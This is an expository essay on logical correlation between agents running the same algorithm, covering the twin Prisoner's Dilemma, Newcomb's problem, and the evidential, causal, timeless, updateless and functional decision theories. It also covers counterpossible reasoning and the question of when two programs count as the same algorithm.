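# Logical correlation between agents running the same algorithm, and whether it can be formalised without infinite regress

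## Two copies of one program in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Logical correlation is a link between the outputs of two computations that holds because of what they compute, not because one affects the other. For example, two calculators in different cities show the same product for the same pair of numbers, though no signal passes between them. The idea matters in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, because an agent may be a computation with copies running elsewhere. Some theorists hold that such an agent should choose as if it were deciding what every copy does. This advice has proved hard to state exactly because the agent has to reason about a program that is reasoning about it, which could lead to an infinite regress, an endless chain of modelling steps.

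The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose both players are copies of one deterministic program, which always returns the same output for the same input. Each copy receives the same description of the game and knows that its opponent is a copy. They play once, and each cares only about its own payoff. The copies will make the same move, so the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects cannot occur. Which move should the program make?

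Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs but replaced people with programs, partly to avoid questions of free will and backwards causation. He also addressed the objection that two copies of one program are a single individual, so there is no game to play. Two long programs could differ everywhere except in the subroutine they call when they meet this game. They could keep different records of past games and do different work, but would still make the same move in this game. Howard concluded that such programs are separate individuals, just as human twins are.

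### Dominance and superrationality

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting yields one unit more either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Howard also argues for defecting because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone), and because a defector is sure of at least 1 while a cooperator may get 0. He thinks dominance is the most powerful of these arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a player needs to know only its own payoffs to use the dominance argument.

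The game theorist Anatol Rapoport made the opposing argument in 1966, and Howard retells it. Two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, just as two good students will get the same answer to the same sum. They will therefore either both defect and get 1 each, or both cooperate and get 2 each, so a rational player cooperates. Howard calls the argument unusual and notes that Rapoport did not press it strongly.

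Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, did press this argument, and called players who reason this way superrational. They are rational, they rely on one another to be rational, they rely on one another to rely on that, and so on. Hofstadter expected people to object that this was a belief in magic, and he answered with an example from arithmetic. A schoolgirl in one county and a schoolboy in another both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. If she first writes 49 and then corrects herself, she changes her belief about what he wrote, without supposing that his answer has changed. On this view, a player who moves from D to C should revise her opinion of the other player's move in the same way. Randomising is no better than always cooperating. If both players cooperate with the same probability p, independently of each other, each can expect 1 + p with the payoffs above, which is greatest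 when p is 1.

Hofstadter also tried the game on twenty friends, with somewhat different payoffs and each playing against all the others. Each would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, explained that his choice would not affect anybody else's. The result is evidence against the hope that intelligent people will find superrationality obvious, but it has little bearing on exact copies. Hofstadter had to assume that there was a single rational answer and that all his friends would find it, whereas two runs of one deterministic program make the same move without any such assumption.

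Even if we grant that the players' choices match, the argument has a gap. If C is the only rational choice, then a world where all rational players choose D is impossible, but the argument depends on comparing the payoffs in that world with those in the world where they all choose C. Hofstadter partly recognised this problem. He conceded that "choice" is a misleading word for what his players do, since schoolchildren don't choose the answer to a division problem, but he still compared the two worlds.

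### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of conditional

Philosophers had already been debating a puzzle with the same structure, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

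In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other does not take the thousand. The payoffs in the table above have the same structure, since a player gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. The other player takes the predictor's role. Lewis thought it did not matter whether the prediction comes before the choice, or whether anybody regards it as a prediction, so long as the agent cannot affect it. The best predictive process Lewis could think of was to simulate the agent by putting a replica of it in a replica of the predicament and watching what it does, and a second copy of the program is such a replica.

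Newcomb's problem divides decision theorists because two readings of the word "if" give different answers to it. To evaluate an act, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability if one performs the act, and adds up the results. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. Gibbard and Harper's version of causal decision theory, developed in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), uses the probability of a counterfactual of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen", interpreted to follow only causal influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between auspicious acts, which are good news, and efficacious acts, which bring about good results.

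In the twin dilemma the two theories part company. For the evidential theorist, the other copy certainly cooperates given that this one does, and certainly defects given that this one does. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting 1, and the advice is to cooperate. The causal calculation appears in Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Let p be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Nothing this copy does can influence that, so p stays the same whichever act it considers:

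- cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting wins by exactly 1 for every value of p, which is the dominance argument over again.

Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree even when the copies are imperfect. Lewis showed that they diverge once the predictive process is more reliable than (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. This threshold is 0.5005 for prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, and 0.75 for the twin dilemma, where the prizes are 1 and 2. Soares and Fallenstein mention an artificial agent whose programmers can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. With the twin dilemma's payoffs, an evidential reasoner in that position values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2.

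Lewis would defect no matter how alike the players were or how sure they were of deciding alike. He reasoned that a player's choice does not affect the other's move, so a player who defects is better off than he would have been had he cooperated. Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not accepted what his own points implied, and proposed the word "quasi-causing" for an agent's relation to the acts of its exact double. On Leslie's view, if I throw a stone here, my double throws one there, and this is as good as causation for getting things done.

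The dispute between the two theories is unresolved. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer than those who take both, and their supporters think this shows that taking one box is rational. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, and still hold that the act itself is irrational.

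Evidential theory has its own problem, which Yudkowsky (2010) illustrates in *Timeless Decision Theory* with an invented gene. Carriers tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Among carriers, 89 percent of those who chew die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't; among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing lowers the risk in both groups, but it is also evidence of carrying the gene, because most chewers are carriers. An agent that refuses the gum to avoid this evidence raises its own risk. Some evidential theorists argue that their theory permits chewing, using the "tickle defence", but its proponents believe that it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

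### Choosing the output of the shared program

A third proposal aims to recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein, who credit the idea to Wei Dai and, independently, to Yudkowsky, argue that the causal theorist is wrong to imagine one machine's physical output changing while the other's stays fixed. The theorist should instead imagine a change in the output of the algorithm that both machines run. If that algorithm returns C, both copies cooperate and each gets 2; if it returns D, both defect and each gets 1. So the algorithm should return C, even though the agent gives no weight to its twin's payoff. The agent should still chew the gum, because the gene influences the decision but does not run the agent's decision procedure, so a different decision would not change the gene. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are attempts to turn this proposal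 into a general rule.

The advice claims an acausal dependence, in which the other copy's move depends on this copy's choice although the choice does not cause it. Someone can find this claim attractive and still not know how to write the program. Howard saw that if two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever answers. Copies that use simulation can't avoid this, because if one simulates its opponent, so does the other. Hofstadter wrote that superrational thinkers take in the whole tower of reasoning about reasoning "in a finite swoop", but he gave no procedure for doing it, and Demski observes that he never published a full theory of superrationality. Apart from the problem of running time, the players' rules may fail to determine a unique pair of moves. If one player's rule is to match its opponent and the other's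 is to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both players' rule is to match, two pairs do, and the rules don't select between them.

The other difficulty is a sharper form of the gap in Hofstadter's argument. A deterministic program has only one output on a given input. If that output is C, the statement "if this program returned D, each copy would get 1" has a premise as impossible as 507 divided by 13 being 49. Such a statement is called a logical counterfactual or, in philosophy, a counterpossible. An agent that is certain of its own output can't use conditional probability to evaluate it, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined under the usual definition. Yet some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick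 to solve. We can describe how internet cryptography would fail if P = NP were true, and the description would seem just as good after somebody proved it false.

### Programs and proofs

Work on both difficulties uses terms from mathematical logic. Source code is a finite string of symbols, so one program can take another's code, or its own, as input. A fixed coding scheme assigns each string a whole number, called its Gödel number. Ken Binmore suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads, and Howard took the idea from him.

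A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules of inference, in which a machine can check whether a given string is a proof. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard formal system for the whole numbers. Because numbers can code programs and the steps of their runs, PA can express statements such as "program A returns C", which Soares and Fallenstein write as A() = C. If A halts and returns D, PA can prove A() = D by setting out the steps of the run, so it also refutes A() = C. By the principle of explosion, on which a contradiction implies everything, PA then proves every conditional that begins "if A() = C", including both "if A() = C, the payoff is 2" and "if A() = C, the payoff is 0". Ordinary implication alone therefore cannot express what would follow if A returned C instead of D.

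Proofs are finite strings too, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. In PA's language, □P is the statement that PA proves P. PA cannot in general prove that □P implies P. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this implication only when it can prove P itself.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. The statement ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove this statement unless PA is inconsistent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of DefectBot, a program that returns D whatever its input. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one, so PA would have to prove its own consistency to rule out such a proof. The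 stronger system PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, does prove that no such proof exists.

Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency because it requires everything the system proves to be true of the ordinary whole numbers. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent produces another consistent system, but one that is unsound because the added axiom is false. An agent that cooperates once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate needs a sound proof system. Otherwise, it could cooperate on the basis of a valid proof and receive 0 because its opponent defects.

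## How decision theories represent logical correlation

To choose the output of a shared program, an agent needs a model of the world that represents that output separately from the behaviour of any one machine. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, argued for such a model using two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, each about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose an engineer has inspected every transistor in both machines but has not done the multiplication. When she hears that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she can conclude that the Venus calculator does too, even before light could travel from one planet to the other. The displays are logically correlated, in that she can infer one from the other even though she already knew the complete physical starting state of both machines.

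### The missing node

Decision theorists often model a situation with a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Ordinary correlations fit into such graphs easily. If someone on Earth writes the same message on two cards and mails one to Mars and the other to Venus, opening the envelope on Mars reveals what is in the envelope on Venus, because the contents have a common cause. Someone who read the message before it left Earth learns nothing more about the card on Venus by opening the envelope on Mars. In general, two nodes are independent for an observer who knows the values of all their ancestors and of none of their common descendants.

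The engineer knows all the physical ancestors of the two displays, so this rule makes the displays independent. Yudkowsky later quantified the error. In his 2010 version, calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune multiply 678 by 987, and a trustworthy source reports that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. With no other information, the engineer gives each answer a probability of 50 percent. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25 percent chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. A ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25, but nobody who trusts the calculators would pay 10 cents for it.

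Adding a node for the unknown product, with an arrow to each display, solves the problem. Seeing one display now changes the engineer's estimate of the product, and therefore of what the other display shows. She gives a probability of 50 percent to both showing 669,186 and 50 percent to both showing 669,168. Nobody observes the new node directly, but she can infer its value from a pocket calculator or by long multiplication. Once she knows the product, only an accident such as a stray cosmic ray could make a display surprise her, and an accident to the display in Mongolia tells her nothing about the one on Neptune. The node also lets her handle conflicting evidence. If two of three calculators show 56,088 and the other shows 56,086, she can treat the displays as slightly unreliable measurements of one quantity.

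Yudkowsky does not suppose that an abstract number reaches into the world and lights up the displays. The node stands for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation whose definition is fully known. He draws it like a cause because this uncertainty obeys the same rules of inference as uncertainty about a hidden physical cause. Some statisticians would refuse to give a fixed product a probability at all. His answer is that people who have to act on such questions behave as if it had one. Someone forced to stake his life either on the product being 669,168 or on a fair coin landing heads four times in a row would sensibly choose the product. (He would die, as it happens, since the answer is 669,186.)

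### Setting one's own output

Timeless decision theory is a rule for choosing with the kind of graph that the engineer uses only to predict. The agent treats its decision as the output of a computation, and gives that output a node with an arrow to every physical system that runs the computation.

To work out what would follow from an act, the theory borrows a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One cuts the arrows leading into a node, sets the node to a chosen value, and recalculates everything downstream while leaving the rest of the graph alone. Causal decision theorists perform this surgery on the node for the agent's physical act. In the twin dilemma the other copy's move is not downstream of that node, so it stays put. Timeless decision theorists perform the surgery on the node for the computation's output, and both copies' moves are downstream of that. In *Ingredients of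 Timeless Decision Theory* the rule is to return the action a that maximises

Σ U(o) × P(this computation returns a ↪ o | rest of the universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the value of each. The hooked arrow means that o would follow if surgery set this computation's output to a. Because the formula sets its own output instead of calculating it, the agent does not have to run itself again to find that output. The agent also takes its own starting state as known, so the upbringing or genes that produced this state give it no further information about its decision.

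In the chewing-gum problem, this rule differs from evidential decision theory in how it treats genes. In Yudkowsky's graph for one version of that problem, the gene affects both throat abscesses and which computation a person runs. It has no arrow into the output of either computation, because a gene can determine who runs a computation but not what it returns. If the computation run by carriers returned "don't chew", all carriers would abstain. Abstaining would then no longer be evidence against having the gene, and more carriers would get abscesses. An agent that reasons this way therefore chews the gum.

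Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed a successor to the timeless theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. They say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies the output of a calculator in Paris would have written something else if the calculation had come out differently. Coincidental similarities do not count as subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

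Their rule is easiest to understand beside the causal one. Here E is the expected value of the payoff V, and do(…) marks the node on which the agent performs surgery:

- causal: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]
- functional: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

ACT is the physical act, and OBS = x means the agent has observed x. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure given the probabilities P, the graph G and the observations x.

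In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. She doesn't need to run the agent's program if she has an accurate model of what it computes. Surgery on ACT doesn't change the probability that the opaque box is full, so a causal agent takes both boxes. A functional agent sets the output of its procedure, and the prediction depends on that output. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if the output is "one box" and 0.01 if it is "both boxes", so the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000 respectively.

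Causal theorists have not accepted this account of the difference between a predictor and a gene. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) presents a series of cases that starts with a lesion causing both a desire to smoke and cancer, and ends with Newcomb's problem. It challenges anyone who rejects the causal answer to Newcomb's problem to say where in the series they first reject it. The paper argues that even when the lesion affects the decision rule a person uses, functional decision theory should agree with the causal theory and recommend smoking, because what other users of the rule decide is irrelevant to the smoker. Yudkowsky and Soares would first reject the causal answer where the predictor appears, because she reasons about what the agent will do, unlike a lesion.

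The two formulas also treat observations differently. A causal agent that observes x revises its probabilities for everything else, whereas a functional agent changes only the node it operates on, from its output on the old input to its output on the new one. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take it alone upon seeing it full. On both the causal and the evidential theory, an agent that sees the million should also take the thousand. A functional agent leaves the thousand, because its output on the input "both boxes are full" is also what the predictor was trying to predict.

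### Dai's updateless theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) starts from code instead of graphs. Its agent has source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. To choose its output, the agent considers the consequences of S returning Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

The most immediate consequences are computational. Any program that calls S on X as a subroutine receives Y, and someone who knows the program can trace what it does next. Dai called a wider class logical consequences. A program may never call S but instead call a different subroutine, S′, that always returns the same output as S for the same input. The choice of Y then also determines what that program receives. The relation can be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or matches S on only some inputs.

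Dai modelled the physical world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program the world is, so it has a list of candidates P1, P2, P3 and so on. It also has a utility function over their possible execution histories. For each possible output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution over those histories, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. The distribution comes from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which assigns probabilities to the logical consequences of each output. Dai did not define this subroutine, because handling uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem.

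One of his examples shows both the appeal of the theory and the size of the gap. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai wrote this as a short program that starts the agent with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S on the input "heads", and if it lands tails, the program calls a prediction function that examines S. An agent that updates on learning that the coin landed heads drops the tails run from its calculations and keeps its money. Dai's agent still cares about both runs, which is why people call the theory updateless. If Omega predicts perfectly, paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

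Suppose Omega is fallible and returning "pay" raises the probability of a favourable prediction by d. Paying then changes the average payoff by 5,000d − 50 dollars, so it is worthwhile when d is more than 1 percent. The value of d has to come from the mathematical intuition subroutine. Dai's theory therefore explains what an agent should do with a measure of logical correlation, but not how the agent could obtain one.

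### Correlation that disappears

The two calculators' displays are correlated in the engineer's probabilities only while she doesn't know the product. Once she has done the multiplication, she is certain of both displays, so learning what the calculator on Mars shows cannot change what she expects on Venus. Her probabilities then contain no correlation, even though the machines still compute the same product. The same would always be true for an agent that knew every logical implication of its beliefs.

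This becomes a practical problem when the computation is another player's decision. Dai considered two agents that reason in similar but not identical ways and play the Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, with the later mover seeing the earlier one's move. An agent that updates in the normal way loses the correlation as soon as it sees the move. Dai's agent does not update on what it sees, so the correlation survives. But if the later mover also has the more powerful computer, it can calculate the other agent's move by simulating it. It then knows the move as a mathematical fact, so it has no uncertainty left to correlate and defects. The weaker agent expects this and defects too. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, each gets 1 when both could have had 2.

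A sufficiently powerful machine can keep simulating the weaker one until it runs out of time and has to answer, so the simulation produces a plain C or D even if the earlier move depends on the later one. Whether the loss occurs in Dai's theory depends on the undefined subroutine. If the subroutine tries to be as accurate as possible, it will run the simulation whenever it can. The stronger agent might do better with a less thorough subroutine, but Dai's rule optimises only the agent's output, not how the subroutine reasons. Choosing not to simulate is no general solution either, since an agent playing rock-paper-scissors should certainly simulate its opponent if it can. Dai added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

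To compare its options, a timeless agent must imagine its computation returning different outputs, all but one of which are impossible. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that the agent does not yet know which outputs are impossible. He compares it to Fermat's Last Theorem, which people could coherently suppose was false until someone proved it, after which the supposition led to a visible contradiction. The defence works only if the agent remains uncertain of its own output until it has finished deciding.

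### Choosing a whole policy

In 2010 Dai found a problem that his original rule could not solve even for exact copies. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

The copy that sees the number 1 considers what would follow if S returned A on input 1, which depends on what this implies about S on input 2. If it implies that S also returns A on input 2, then by symmetry B on one input implies B on the other, and both options seem to be worth nothing. If A on one input instead implies B on the other, then B implies A, and both options seem to be worth $10. Either way, the copy is indifferent and may as well choose A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

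Dai's remedy was to have the agent put its input aside and compare policies, meaning complete rules that give an output for every possible input. There are four of them here:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The agent breaks the tie between the two best policies by a fixed method, such as taking whichever comes first in the list. It looks up the policy's output for its own number only after making that choice. The copies run the same procedure, so they pick the same policy, but they act differently because their numbers differ.

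One could save the original rule by giving the agent a mathematical intuition that happened to favour A on input 1 and B on input 2, but whoever built in that intuition would already have chosen the policy by other means. Dai had also hoped that agents with different programs and different goals could reach a good and fair outcome by each pursuing its own preferences while taking logical correlations into account. He concluded that if this method can fail among copies of one agent that want the same thing, it may well fail among agents that differ in both program and goals.

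Choosing a policy and treating one's output as shared are separate ideas. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) traces both to Dai's theory and gives a blackmail case that needs both. A researcher can release a virus that will cost both himself and a wealthy artificial agent $150 million, unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if reading the agent's source code makes him confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A causal agent that chooses policies refuses, because that policy keeps the researcher from releasing the virus.

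Now suppose the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent has a chance to rewrite itself after he obtains the copy. The agent cannot causally affect that copy or what the researcher concludes from it, so even a causal agent that chooses policies pays. To refuse, it has to recognise that the original code, faced with the same chance to rewrite itself, will reach whatever conclusion the agent is reaching now.

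MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two ideas more systematically. Their graphs include a node for the agent's decision rule as well as one for its decision. In the twin dilemma, changing the decision rule could mean two things. It could mean changing the result of compiling the source code on one machine, which leaves the twin alone, or changing how that code compiles everywhere, which changes the twin too. They call a graph of the latter kind logical-causal. Combining the evidential, causal and functional theories with a choice between actions and policies gives six theories:

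| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, choosing actions | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, choosing actions | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, choosing actions | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, choosing policies | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, choosing policies | one box | one box | defect |
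| Functional, choosing policies | one box | one box | cooperate |

The transparent boxes problem tests whether an agent chooses policies. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a policy of taking only the full box earns $990,010 on average, and a policy of taking both earns about $11,000. The twin dilemma distinguishes the causal theory from the other two, and choosing policies does not help the causal agent there.

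The table also shows that an ordinary causal arrow can sometimes replace a logical node. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may measure things that the decision theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity. The prediction then responds to a change of decision theory. Such an arrow cannot connect twins whose shared code was fixed long before, if changing one twin leaves the other unchanged.

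### Where the graph comes from

The functional rule requires the graph as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any logical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which the sentence is true, but they did not know how to define one. They describe discovering the graph's structure as perhaps the largest open problem in the field.

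Yudkowsky and Soares also considered an agent that tries to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function f in place of its actual function d. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem is predicting d. To keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent has to imagine every predictor of d behaving as if d behaved like f, which is the same impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unproved conjectures that may be false, and an agent only needs to know how its own output affects other things. Both points give some reason to expect that a method exists, but neither provides one.

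Causal theorists also take their graphs as given in philosophical examples, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2009, but they can say how an agent might learn one. MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which an experimenter finds similar agents in the same situation, assigns them actions at random in a way no predictor can foresee, and records what happens. Nobody has described a comparable experiment for logical variables. We can imagine all copies of a program compiling differently, but we can't say, even in principle, what observations would reveal the effects. MacDermott and colleagues call this the theory's epistemic problem.

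Soares and Fallenstein examined what a complete version of the graph method would need. Given a graph with a node for its own algorithm, the agent sets that node to each available action in turn, traces the effects through the graph to calculate expected utility, and chooses the action with the highest value. But drawing the graph requires separating algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in an opponent's program even if that program were written in another language or deliberately disguised.

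Recognising copies would still not be enough, because an opponent's move can depend on the agent's algorithm without the opponent being a copy. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The correct graph has two arrows into the opponent's move, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of randomness. With that graph, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so cooperating is better. A search for copies would miss this opponent and leave out the arrow from the agent's algorithm, on which the answer depends.

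Even when the graph has all its nodes, the agent needs a rule for which of them change when its own output changes. An algorithm that copies the agent 80 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing clearly changes. The effect is much less clear for an algorithm that never refers to the agent but whose output correlates with the agent's, or for another player who relies on an imperfect model of the agent's behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general account of how changing one logical fact affects another. They also observed that such an account would make the graph unnecessary. The environment is itself an algorithm that contains the agent, so one could apply the account directly to the environment and calculate the payoff from each output.

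## What counts as the same algorithm

An agent that sets the output of its own algorithm has to know which other systems run that algorithm. For exact copies the answer seems obvious, but one can make the copies less alike by degrees. Take a program that plays the twin dilemma and compare it with each of these:

- a byte-identical copy
- a translation into another programming language that goes through the same steps
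- a program that uses a different method but always returns the same output, as when one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time and another calculates n(n + 1)/2
- a program that gives the same output in this game but not in some others
- a person who merely reasons in a similar way

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether two systems compute the same function, and they allow that two calculators with different designs can do so. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, so two different methods of adding whole numbers compute the same function. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai uses a looser standard, letting a choice have consequences for a program that matches the agent on only some inputs.

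### Text, behaviour and proof

Identical text is the easiest criterion to check, and programs that compare source code rely on it. It is too strict, because adding a blank line to one of two identical programs makes them count as different. It is also not quite sufficient, because the same text can give different results in different languages. The expression 7/2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3.

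Identical behaviour, meaning the same output for every input, comes closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but no general method can detect it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs compute a function with a given property and others don't, no program can decide in every case which ones do. Computing the same function as a particular agent is such a property.

No program can reliably test whether two programs behave identically on every input. Let K be a program that returns C on every input. For any program M, we can write a program B that, given input n, runs M for n steps, then returns D if M has halted by that point and C if it has not. B always gives an answer, and it behaves exactly like K if and only if M never halts. A reliable test for identical behaviour could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever halts, and Alan Turing proved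 in 1936 that no program can do that.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from recognising that many particular pairs of programs are equivalent. If two programs are sure to halt, we can also compare them on a single input by running both, which is enough for a game played once. But an agent that runs its opponent to make the comparison again faces Howard's problem of two programs simulating each other.

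Under a third criterion, provable sameness, two programs count as the same if a chosen formal system proves that they always return the same output. PA can prove this for the two ways of adding whole numbers. In other cases, the answer depends on the system. Let G be a program that takes a number n, checks whether n codes a proof in PA that 0 = 1, and returns D if it does and C otherwise. If PA is consistent, G always returns C, just as K does. PA cannot prove that G and K always agree, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 can prove it. PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent proves that G and K differ on some input.

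| Programs compared | Same text | Same behaviour | PA proves same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies in one language | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding 1 to n, and using the formula | no | yes | yes |
| G and K | no | yes, if PA is consistent | no, if PA is consistent |
| Programs that agree only in this game | no | no | no |

Even a stronger sound system cannot prove every true statement that two always-halting programs behave alike. If it could, we could find out whether M halts by running M while searching for a proof that B matches K. Eventually either M would halt or the search would find a proof, which contradicts Turing's result. The problem is milder for a single input, since PA can prove that G and K agree on any particular number by writing out both runs.

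Provable equivalence between programs also doesn't settle how an opponent's output depends on agent A's. One could try to work this out by rewriting the opponent's program as a provably equivalent one that calls A, then replacing A's output with a different one, but the result depends on which equivalent program we choose. Suppose A returns 0 and the opponent's program returns 5. That program is provably equivalent to one that calculates 5 + 10 × A, because the extra term is zero, and replacing A's output with 1 gives 15. It is also provably equivalent to one that calculates 5 − 3 × A, where the same replacement gives 2. We could forbid such rewriting and replace only the parts of the original program that are provably equivalent to A. We would then need a definition of a part, and it is hard to see what that would be when the "program" is a physical world with computers somewhere inside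 it.

### Whether physics settles the function

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The foreign calculator may be computing the negative of each answer, or people in that country may use the sign to mark positive numbers, in which case the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes here, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we choose to interpret its outputs. If so, functional decision theory recommends taking one box on one interpretation of a predictor's simulation and both boxes on another.

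One could look for a theory of when a physical process carries out a computation. Most such theories require a mapping from physical states to computational states, and MacAskill points out that many mappings usually exist. Some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. An agent imagining a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, and that difference could matter far more than anything else at stake in the decision.

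Defenders can answer the calculator example without settling whether the two algorithms are the same. If 2 + 2 came to 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one would show 5 with a minus sign, so both displays depend on the sum however we read them. This reply doesn't resolve the economy example. MacAskill also expects any account of when one process depends on another's algorithm to face the same problem.

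In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski accepts that the indeterminacy is a real problem but thinks other decision theories share it when the agent is a physical computer program. He also thinks other questions, such as whether an organism suffers, depend on facts about which computations are running. He suggests that logical dependence may be partly subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are, though he grants that less indeterminacy is better. These replies suggest that the missing theory is worth having, but they don't supply it.

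MacAskill has a related worry about predictors that don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor bases its predictions on nationality. Functional decision theory would seem to treat this as a statistical correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested accepting that result. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

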